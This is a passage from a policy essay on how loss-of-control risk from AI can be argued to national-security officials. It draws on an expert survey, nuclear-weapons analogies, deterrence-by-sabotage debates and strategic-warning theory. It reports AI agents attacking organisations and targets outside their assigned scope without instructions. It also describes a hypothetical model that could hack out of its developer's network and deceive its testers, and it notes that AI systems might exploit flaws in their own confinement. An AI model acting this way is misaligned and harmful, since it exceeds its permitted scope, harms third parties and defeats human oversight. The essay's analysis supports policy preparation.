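We can't tell from the survey how often this happens. Many respondents worried about both misuse and loss of control, but nobody knows whether the first worry led to the second. The comments don't make this clear either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in one place that most respondents thought the security community took misalignment and the erosion of oversight too lightly, but in another they attribute the hardest safety concerns to "a smaller but insistent group".

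Cyberattack probably makes a better bridge than biology. An AI system needs somebody's hands to make a biological weapon, so the human attacker stays at the centre of the story. It can break into a network by itself. The cybersecurity specialists in the survey seem to have noticed. Besides the 48% who said that regaining control of a system that had exceeded its scope would depend on implementation, 28% were somewhat confident that operators could do it, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and nobody was highly confident. (The published shares add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly too high.)

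A demonstration of misuse can also raise concerns about what a model does without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra on a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. That summer, AI agents had also attacked real organisations without instructions to do so. An official who came to see whether a criminal could use the model would now have to ask what it might do for a user with no criminal purpose.

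## Analogies with nuclear weapons

People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons because national security professionals already deal with that technology, which could destroy the country that owns it along with its enemies. Some use the comparison to argue for calculating the probability of catastrophe before AI development continues. Others use it to argue for a state crash programme, a balance of deterrence, an inspection regime or better protection against accidents. An official can accept one of these comparisons and reject the rest, and each has different flaws.

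### Compton's number

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could start a fusion reaction in the air and burn off the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later denied that there had ever been such a chance. Los Alamos physicists explained in a 1946 report that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reaction could supply it.

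In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner write that they wanted a "Compton constant" for AI, meaning how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control against the benefits. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has used the term for the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control. If Buck's account is right, Compton's own figure was the most risk he would accept, which differs from both of these uses.

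Officials can cite the story as a respectable precedent for asking who has calculated the danger and who has the authority to call a halt. But it doesn't make an estimate about AI as reliable as a physics calculation. The Institute for Security and Technology writes on its project page that there were no clear right answers then, as now, but physicists in the 1940s did find one, using measured reaction rates. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI systems escape control, which is probably one reason the survey's respondents disagreed so widely about the odds.

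The limits aren't comparable either, because the survey's most common answer, below 1%, covers both Compton's three in a million and a risk about 3,000 times higher.

### A crash programme

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and took roughly three years. Companies such as DuPont did much of the work, but the government paid for it and owned the result. The proposals for an AGI programme that Congress received in 2024 invoked the Manhattan Project by name and expressed a similar urgency.

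A government project to build AGI would start from a different position than the Manhattan Project did. Kissinger and Allison (2023) point out in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas scientists at private companies are far ahead of any government effort in AI. A government would therefore have to buy, direct or take over work that already exists. The project would also have no agreed test of success. Everyone who watched the first atomic test in July 1945 knew that the bomb worked, but experts don't agree on what result would show that a system is AGI.

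An official who hears "a Manhattan Project for AI" also can't tell from the phrase alone what the speaker wants. The congressional commission used it for a race to AGI, while Beall used it for research on keeping AI under control.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. Kissinger and Allison write that by 1962, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Once each side could be sure of destroying the other after being attacked, neither could gain from attacking. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

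The 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the US national commission on AI, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if a country close to superintelligence keeps control of the system, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals will therefore try to stop the project by degrading its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroying its data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try for a monopoly.

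MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy. The other two are keeping advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, and staying competitive with China. The name did much to publicise MAIM. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* observes that nuclear-sounding acronyms are very good at catching attention.

The strategists whose field it borrows from were less impressed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, gave the first detailed response from RAND, within weeks. Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

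- The threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold exists at which to attack.
- A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it, so the threat may encourage a sprint.
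- Two powers that threaten war over ambiguous evidence would watch each other with near-paranoia, in what the RAND analysts called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr adds that MAD kept the peace because a first strike was futile, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Without a clear threshold, even a small chance of misjudging a rival's progress adds up over repeated reviews. Suppose two rival governments each review the other's progress every three months, with a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break through. Over five years they make 40 reviews between them, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The 2% is invented for illustration. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

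Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. RAND had called threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They answered that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They also argued that military cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on AI data centres, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their job even when the stakes are low. On this view, MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do whether or not anyone adopts it as doctrine.

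That reply weakens the objection about credibility, because a government could damage a training run without firing hundreds of missiles. But a secret ability to sabotage doesn't deter a rival who is unaware of it, and if a government reveals how it got into a network, the rival can shut it out. A president with cyber commands would also still need a way to decide when to use them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but accepts that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it. Better defences for AI projects could make things worse. The paper warns that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic missiles would remain.

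Mazarr wants the two powers to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up their own development, improve intelligence and make their societies and AI infrastructure harder to damage. His proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* identifies a related premise of MAIM, that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States gets far enough ahead. If Chinese leaders expect to stay close behind, they have much less reason to threaten war.

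Nuclear weapons also differ from AGI in that a country can own them for decades and never use them. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for people who fear loss of control, making AGI and "firing" it are the same action. This explains why states following MAIM have to threaten a project before it is finished, and why the reassurance officials take from decades of nuclear restraint doesn't apply to AGI.

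### Kissinger, Allison and the Baruch Plan

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of the Cuban missile crisis, published an essay on AI in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They draw the lesson from the Cold War that even bitter rivals find some common interests. Washington and Moscow banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, tried to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Kissinger and Allison regard the United States and China as the only AI superpowers of 2023, with little time to agree on rules. The essay proposes a summit, a joint advisory group of scientists and eventually an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

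Kissinger and Allison are more open about the limits of the comparison than many people who cite them. Besides the role of private companies, they name two differences. The first is that warheads are physical objects that the other side can count, while AI is digital and hard to observe. They don't explain how an IAEA for AI would inspect something so hard to observe. The second is that AI is moving too fast for long negotiations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, but they mention experts who thought machines might begin to set their own objectives within five years.

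They also cite nuclear history to argue against more drastic remedies. In their view, Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI repeat nuclear-era schemes that failed because leading states would have had to subordinate their sovereignty.

The best-known of those schemes is the Baruch Plan. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations to propose an international authority that would take over all atomic weapons. The United States would share its atomic secrets, and no country could build a bomb. But the United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and its representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan.

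Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be weak or cynical. Secrecy played a large and perhaps harmful part. Scientists had influence but needed political skill, and governments mostly acted without a clear plan. The study helps answer an official who calls international control of AI unthinkable, since an American president once offered something more drastic, but it is not evidence that such an offer would succeed.

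In 1946 the United States held every atomic bomb and could offer to hand them over. An international authority for AI would need the consent of two rival states and several companies. The dispute over who gives up what first would be at least as hard to settle as it was then.

### What an inspector can count

Uranium enrichment shows how much nuclear inspectors get from physics. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges split it into a small enriched product, at about 4% for reactor fuel or 90% for a bomb, and a large depleted remainder called tails. No uranium disappears on the way, so two equations must balance:

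Feed = product + tails

Feed × 0.711% = (product × its enrichment) + (tails × their enrichment)

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as an amount that could be enough for a bomb. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium. An enrichment plant needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium to produce it, if the leftover uranium (the "tails") contains 0.3% uranium-235. The same feed would yield about 670 kg of reactor fuel. An inspector can tell which of the two the plant made by weighing the cylinders and sampling their contents, and can count the centrifuges to estimate how long the plant would take to make enough uranium for a bomb.

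Data centres offer something to count too. They need specialised chips from a few manufacturers and large amounts of electricity. Suppose an inspector finds 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could do

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

That caps the size of any training run in the building. But the inspector still doesn't know whether the chips trained a model, answered customers' questions or forecast the weather. Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, whereas no discovery will change how much uranium-235 is in the feed.

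This kind of accounting does not work for model weights. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes, and the original would still be there.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Centrifuges | Chips and data centres |
| Product | Kilograms of uranium at a measurable enrichment | A file |
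| Evidence of theft | Material is missing | Nothing is missing |
| What a count gives | Time needed to make a bomb | Largest possible training run |

Comparing chips to centrifuges is reasonable, with the caveat about what the chips are doing. A thief would also need chips to run thousands of copies of a stolen model, so limits on chips restrict use as well as training. Comparing model weights to enriched uranium is much weaker.

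### Locks on warheads

Fear of accidents and unauthorised launches led American engineers to invent permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a warhead from working without the right codes. The AI counterparts are access controls, monitoring and emergency shutdown. Danzig's warning about loss of control drew partly on this kind of nuclear experience. Rival governments have also cooperated on nuclear safety.

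The analogy between AI safeguards and the lock on a nuclear warhead fails because an AI system that is good at finding software flaws might find one in the software that confines it, while a warhead does nothing to get past its lock. The lock also guards against unauthorised use, but a misaligned system could do harm while its authorised user is running it.

### The comparison with electricity

Some critics think nuclear weapons are the wrong technology to compare with AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. Such technologies spread through the whole economy and change warfare through many different uses. How much a country gains from them depends on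 how well its armed forces and companies adapt.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They oppose non-proliferation because they think governments could hardly enforce it and it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents.

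The objection that AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons is strong against proposals to ban AI or keep it in one country, since no government will give up something with so many peaceful uses. It is weaker against narrower controls. Nuclear physics also has many uses, including power stations and cancer treatment, and governments restricted enriched uranium without restricting physics. The main dispute is whether AI has any component that is as dangerous as enriched uranium and as easy to isolate. Very large training clusters are the best candidate, but only while dangerous abilities require them. AI also differs from electricity in that it can take actions itself. In 2026, AI agents broke into a company's computers during a test.

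### How arms-control specialists respond

No survey seems to have asked arms-control specialists about the analogy, but their reactions in print vary. In 2019, MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* reported Kissinger saying that AI weapons might be harder to control than nuclear ones, because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". Four years later he still thought AI was hard to observe, but he had decided that governments should try to control it anyway.

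In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) examine which features of military AI make arms control difficult and suggest steps that would improve the chances of later agreements. As specialists usually do, they consider whether control is feasible before considering how frightening the weapon is.

Others are more doubtful about China as an arms control partner than about the technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) criticise the Trump administration's defence strategy for claiming without evidence that a decent peace with China is possible, and write that Washington cannot decide this for Beijing. An introduction to their analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, adds the difficulty that the arms are developing "a mind of their own". A reader with such doubts may accept that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and conclude that the United States needs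 more of it.

Specialists also know that nuclear arms control is doing badly. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that the logic that led Cold War rivals to reduce their arms could help with AI. But it also cites the American withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and Russia's suspension of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals, in 2023. A speaker who presents arms control as a proven remedy will sound out of date to these specialists.

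*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. More modest borrowings from arms control may be more persuasive. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* proposes extending the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export rules for materials used in chemical and biological weapons, to cover AI tools that could help people make such weapons. Officials would add items to an existing list instead of founding an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

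The IST survey found support for a limited form of arms control. Of all respondents, 61% wanted the United States to pursue agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Most of the others gave conditional support, and some of them doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked which measures would reduce catastrophic AI risk, international coordination ranked last.

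### Human control of nuclear weapons

In the same survey, all respondents saw a list of possible red lines for AI, and 96% agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
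| AI does not escalate operations autonomously | 65% |
| AI does not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI is not used for mass surveillance | 52% |

Forty-two people answered an optional, more detailed section on nuclear weapons. Half were concerned about bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications, 21% were positive, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views. Among their top three risks, 62% included erroneous AI recommendations, 62% included automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily), and 52% included AI systems whose reasoning people can't inspect. Respondents were more willing to trust software whose steps an operator can trace than language models, whose answers nobody could check in the minutes before a nuclear decision.

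Respondents feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. In the comments, they described a false warning during a crisis, or a malfunction in an automatic retaliation system built by a weaker state. They saw checking compliance with nuclear agreements as the clearest benefit of AI. On arms control, 72% favoured confidence-building measures specific to AI, 62% favoured red lines on particular uses and 59% favoured using AI to verify treaties, while only 26% would rely on informal norms.

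Respondents were judging AI as a component of a nuclear system, where the danger comes from the warheads, so the 96% doesn't show that they consider AI as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable and often makes things up would want to keep it away from warheads, and so would someone who fears superintelligence. Respondents also give up little by agreeing, because American policy already keeps humans in charge of launch decisions, and President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in 2024.

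Support fell by 40 percentage points between nuclear use and lethal force without human authorisation, which suggests that the consensus on nuclear use doesn't extend to AI weapons in general. The survey had no question on whether governments should control powerful AI models as they control nuclear material.

Speakers also shouldn't try to raise alarm by suggesting that AI is about to launch missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, and argues that fixation on this fear crowds out more realistic threats. The simulations show how models play a game, and officials who work on nuclear command know that no such model can launch anything.

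Congress has treated the principle just as narrowly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

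## Transformative AI as a problem of strategic warning

An official can reject every comparison between AI and nuclear weapons and still fear being caught unprepared. Strategic warning is notice of a major threat early enough for leaders to decide and act, and American intelligence agencies have worked on it since Pearl Harbor. Officials can accept the warning argument about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the balance of economic or military power, without believing that such AI is near. They only have to accept that it might arrive within the period they plan for, and that being surprised by it would do more harm than preparing for it.

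In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Chorev and Predd argue that national security leaders rarely choose their own agenda. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad, revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and the invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly not planned for the most difficult outcomes. Chorev and Predd think AI could disrupt their agenda in the same way this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term, so both believers and sceptics should plan for it.

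The audience will know these examples, but all three are cases in which a surprise occurred. A fair sample would also include alarming trends that didn't lead to the feared outcome, such as Japan's economic rise in the 1980s, which many Americans expected to end in dominance. The examples show that surprise is damaging, but not how often a trend like this one leads to a surprise.

### Signals, noise and leaders who wait

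Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the field its basic vocabulary. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, and Washington expected an attack somewhere. Wohlstetter called the clues that pointed to Hawaii "signals" and the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading material "noise." The signals were easy to pick out after the attack, but beforehand they were mixed with equally plausible signs of an attack in Southeast Asia.

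Richard Betts, a political scientist, put more of the blame on leaders. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he argued that the victims of sudden attacks had usually received some warning but had not acted on it in time. Israel put its forces on a costly alert in the spring of 1973, and no attack came. That October, its intelligence chief judged war unlikely until shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked.

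Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst in American intelligence for decades, wrote the field's standard handbook, *Anticipating Surprise*. Analysts using her method list indicators, which are the things an adversary would have to do before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. They then watch for each one. Grabo insisted that a warning fails if it doesn't convince the person who has to act.

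All three wrote about hostile states preparing for war. An AI breakthrough might involve no such preparation, and it might happen in California rather than in a hostile state.

### A surprise from Beijing or from San Francisco

A Chinese programme would be the more familiar problem, because it would need chips, electricity, buildings and researchers, all of which intelligence agencies know how to look for. A halt in publishing can also be an indicator. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

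An American company could surprise its own government just as badly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, treat the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden jump in ability. The companies are best placed to measure it. Each may hesitate to share the figure, however, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulators, and outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signs would be far less reliable. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and researchers directed and checked the work, as the report itself discloses.)

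The table compares the two cases. The company indicators draw on Sarma and colleagues, while those for China are inferences from how analysts follow other state programmes.

| | Chinese programme | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Early indicators | Chip smuggling, new power supplies for data centres, researchers who stop publishing | Share of research done by AI, length of the tasks AI can finish alone |
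| Late indicators | The state takes over companies' computers, security tightens around laboratories | Sudden gains on private tests, an internal model far ahead of the one on sale |
| Who could collect them | Intelligence agencies, export-control officials | Company staff, outside evaluators, government testers with access |
| Main obstacle | Secrecy and deception | Companies choose much of what they share |

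American law restricts spying on Americans, so intelligence agencies can't freely use their methods on the company. The White House has also shown little interest in compelling disclosure. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

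Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Other parts of the government may have known more, but these officials had to ask the company what had happened.

If China stole the weights of an American company's model, it could suddenly gain that model's capabilities without building anything a satellite would notice beforehand. The best indicator would be a breach of the company's network, which the company might not detect or report.

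### When preparation is worth its cost

The claim that surprise costs more than preparation can be written as a rule:

Prepare if *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the damaging surprise, *L* is the loss that preparation would avert, and *C* is the cost of preparing. If preparation costs $1 billion and would avert $100 billion of losses, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. An official who thinks the chance is 3% should pay for preparation, even though the surprise is unlikely.

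Speakers can easily misuse the rule by setting *L* to the damage from the whole disaster, rather than the damage that preparation would prevent. If preparation would prevent a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster, *L* is $100 billion. If it would prevent only a hundredth, *L* falls to $10 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. A sceptical official should therefore ask more about what the money would change than about how bad the disaster could be. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts, since a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether any action would change that chance.

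The probability should be estimated just as carefully. Most of the IST survey's respondents expected AGI by 2035, but that is not a forecast of a surprise that does $100 billion of avoidable damage, because AGI could arrive without one.

False alarms make the rule harder to apply when officials have to respond to individual warnings. Suppose they carry out 1,000 reviews, and a dangerous breakthrough is under way in 10 of them. Their indicators catch 8 of the 10 but go off in 10% of the other 990 reviews, which adds 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, about 7.5%, are real.

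| Cost of each response | Threshold, if it averts $100 billion | Respond to a 7.5% alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, for extra testing and emergency staff | 1% | Yes |
| $10 billion, for halting work at several companies | 10% | No |

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one alarm can justify a modest response without justifying a drastic one. Mazarr objected to deterrence by sabotage on the grounds that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. The same intelligence might still be good enough to justify more testing at home.

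Even the cheap response has the problem Israel faced in 1973. Officials would see about twelve false alarms for each real one, and many would leave their posts having seen only false ones. If they began to ignore nine alarms in ten, they would on average respond to fewer than one of the ten real breakthroughs. So a warning system for AI has to ensure that false alarms cost little money and do little harm to the reputation of whoever raised them.

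### Whether there would be a sign, and who would act on it

In the IST survey, 39% of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39% were sceptical and only 5% were very confident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't make clear whether the 5% are included in the 39% who were confident. Either way, many of the people who might have to give the warning doubt that they would have reliable signs to base it on.

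If transformative AI will arrive without warning signs, preparation has to start now. But an official may reply that a threat without indicators gives analysts nothing to do. Anyone making the argument then has to propose preparations that don't depend on a warning, such as better security for model weights.

The survey also invited comments on the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Respondents most often said that their colleagues underestimate the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others described officials who assume they have time to plan and colleagues who are only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago.

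Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise this as near-universal agreement, which is too strong. The question presupposed a gap, and most respondents were AI specialists describing colleagues who hadn't been asked. Some respondents thought the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others, and one said leaders had focused too much on risk. The comments are good evidence that specialists feel their institutions are slow, but weaker evidence of how fast AI is moving.

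In open comments about signs of a loss of control, respondents also reported that no framework or process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. The survey gives no percentage for this view because it didn't ask about it in a closed question. Answers to a closed question about the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats were consistent with those comments, with 59% of respondents choosing speed of response and 48% choosing legal and regulatory frameworks. Betts also found that the weak point was between the warning and the response.

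### Plans for an AI emergency

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) approach the same gap by asking what the government could do in three hypothetical crises: an AI system escapes control, a foreign government steals a model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

In the first scenario, a company's new model makes its research about ten times faster, up from two to three times with the previous model. Tests suggest the new model may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's secure network. It mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, but the testers doubt they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are worried and don't know whom in the government to call. The company carries on because it fears a less careful competitor will overtake it. Officials have heard of such scenarios but rank them below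 misuse and China, much as many of IST's respondents did two years later.

Most of the paper's ten recommendations address a particular failure in this story. Through regular interviews with developers, the government would learn of the speed-up earlier, and worried employees could call a hotline with trained staff. Inspectors based inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, would see the test results directly. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president's advisers, using plans with agreed triggers that officials had practised in drills.

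The scenario is invented, so it can expose missing procedures but can't show that the crisis is likely. Wasil and colleagues accept this and say they are testing for plausibility rather than certainty, as defence planners do. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes a little further, urging governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because these are becoming more plausible.

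Triggers are hard to design. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also warn against letting indicators set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically after any of them. A trigger that requires senior officials to meet within a week would probably survive better than one that requires them to halt a company's work.

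Some preparations are worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls spending on them "no regret" investment. For example, government experts who can test AI models are useful against hackers this year as well as against a possible superintelligence later. Strict safety requirements that assume AGI within a few years are riskier, because they impose costs on companies and researchers even if the assumption is wrong. An official who doubts that timeline can support funding the experts without supporting the strict requirements.

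### The Pentagon's committee on AI futures

Congress has given the Pentagon a body that could do some of this work. Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill in July 2025 for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the compromise defence bill that December included the idea under the name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

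U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Defense Department to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the services. The committee must meet at least every three months. Its duties include forecasting the path of AI models that could lead to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and considering how commanders could override an AI system. It must send Congress a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027, and its authority ends in December 2027.

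By mid-November 2026 there seemed to be no public record that the committee had met or published anything. Its report was not yet due, and such committees often meet privately, so it may have done work that isn't public. But without a public record, a speaker can't cite the committee as evidence that the Pentagon is ready.

The committee's design also leaves it better placed to warn of a surprise advance in China than of one at an American AI company. The U.S. Congress told it to study adversaries' progress but gave it no power in that section to demand information from American companies. Its listed members come from the defence establishment, and the Commerce Department's AI testers have no seat.

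Other signs from the department are mixed at best. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, whose post carries a seat on the committee, rejected calls for a slowdown in September as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He said up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI in the department before. Oversight has grown more slowly. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

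### The memory of Iraq

Intelligence professionals have reason to distrust anyone who tells them not to wait for proof. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President Bush argued that month that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Nearly a quarter of the IST respondents with government service had served for 20 years or more, long enough for many to remember this well.

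According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty when choosing a response. This resembles the preparation rule but leaves out the cost of the response. A 1% chance can justify a billion-dollar precaution against a $100 billion loss, whereas treating it as certain would justify spending almost $100 billion. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that a tail risk of catastrophe from AI can be used to defend almost any level of spending.

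The analysts of 2002 also tended to read missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons. People who argue that AI may be deceptive can make the same mistake if they treat a failed safety test as evidence of danger and a passed test as possible deception. Models may in fact deceive their testers, but an official who remembers Iraq will notice that no test result could count against the claim that a model is dangerous. A speaker can meet this objection by saying in advance what evidence would lower their estimate of the risk, such as a method that reliably exposes models trained to deceive.

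Some of the bad intelligence before the Iraq war came from Iraqi exiles who had an interest in the war. Much of the information about AI similarly comes from companies that profit from it, and the government can't reliably verify their claims. One IST respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". In Wohlstetter's terms, the signal comes from the same companies whose marketing adds noise.

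Predictions with dates attached can do lasting damage to credibility. Wasil and colleagues cite 2023 testimony in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack. Amodei was predicting an ability, which is much harder to check than an attack, but a busy official may well dismiss his prediction as a false alarm. Independent testing would help because the government could then base its warnings on its own results.

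The last objection is that analysts can't watch for AGI without a definition of it, and some respondents reject the concept altogether. CNAS (2025) replies that uncertainty about what AGI is, or whether it is possible, doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions. That is reasonable for general preparations, but warning indicators have to be specific. In one large survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Two analysts who agreed about the technology could therefore issue warnings 69 years apart if they used different definitions.

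Washington has since made the vocabulary worse. The law on the steering committee mentions AGI four times without defining it. In September 2026 a presidential order told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The legal definition stayed the same, so in official documents the new term covers even spam filters. An analyst who wants to warn about much more capable AI would do better to name the specific ability, such as running a month-long research project without help, and the test that would show it.

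## Why loss-of-control arguments land less well

Even a precise warning about AI systems escaping human control competes with threats that officials rank higher. The people surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ranked misuse well ahead of ceding agency to AI, but the median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at one in three. A speaker who assumes this audience thinks the danger is imaginary will often be wrong.

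### Disbelief or low priority

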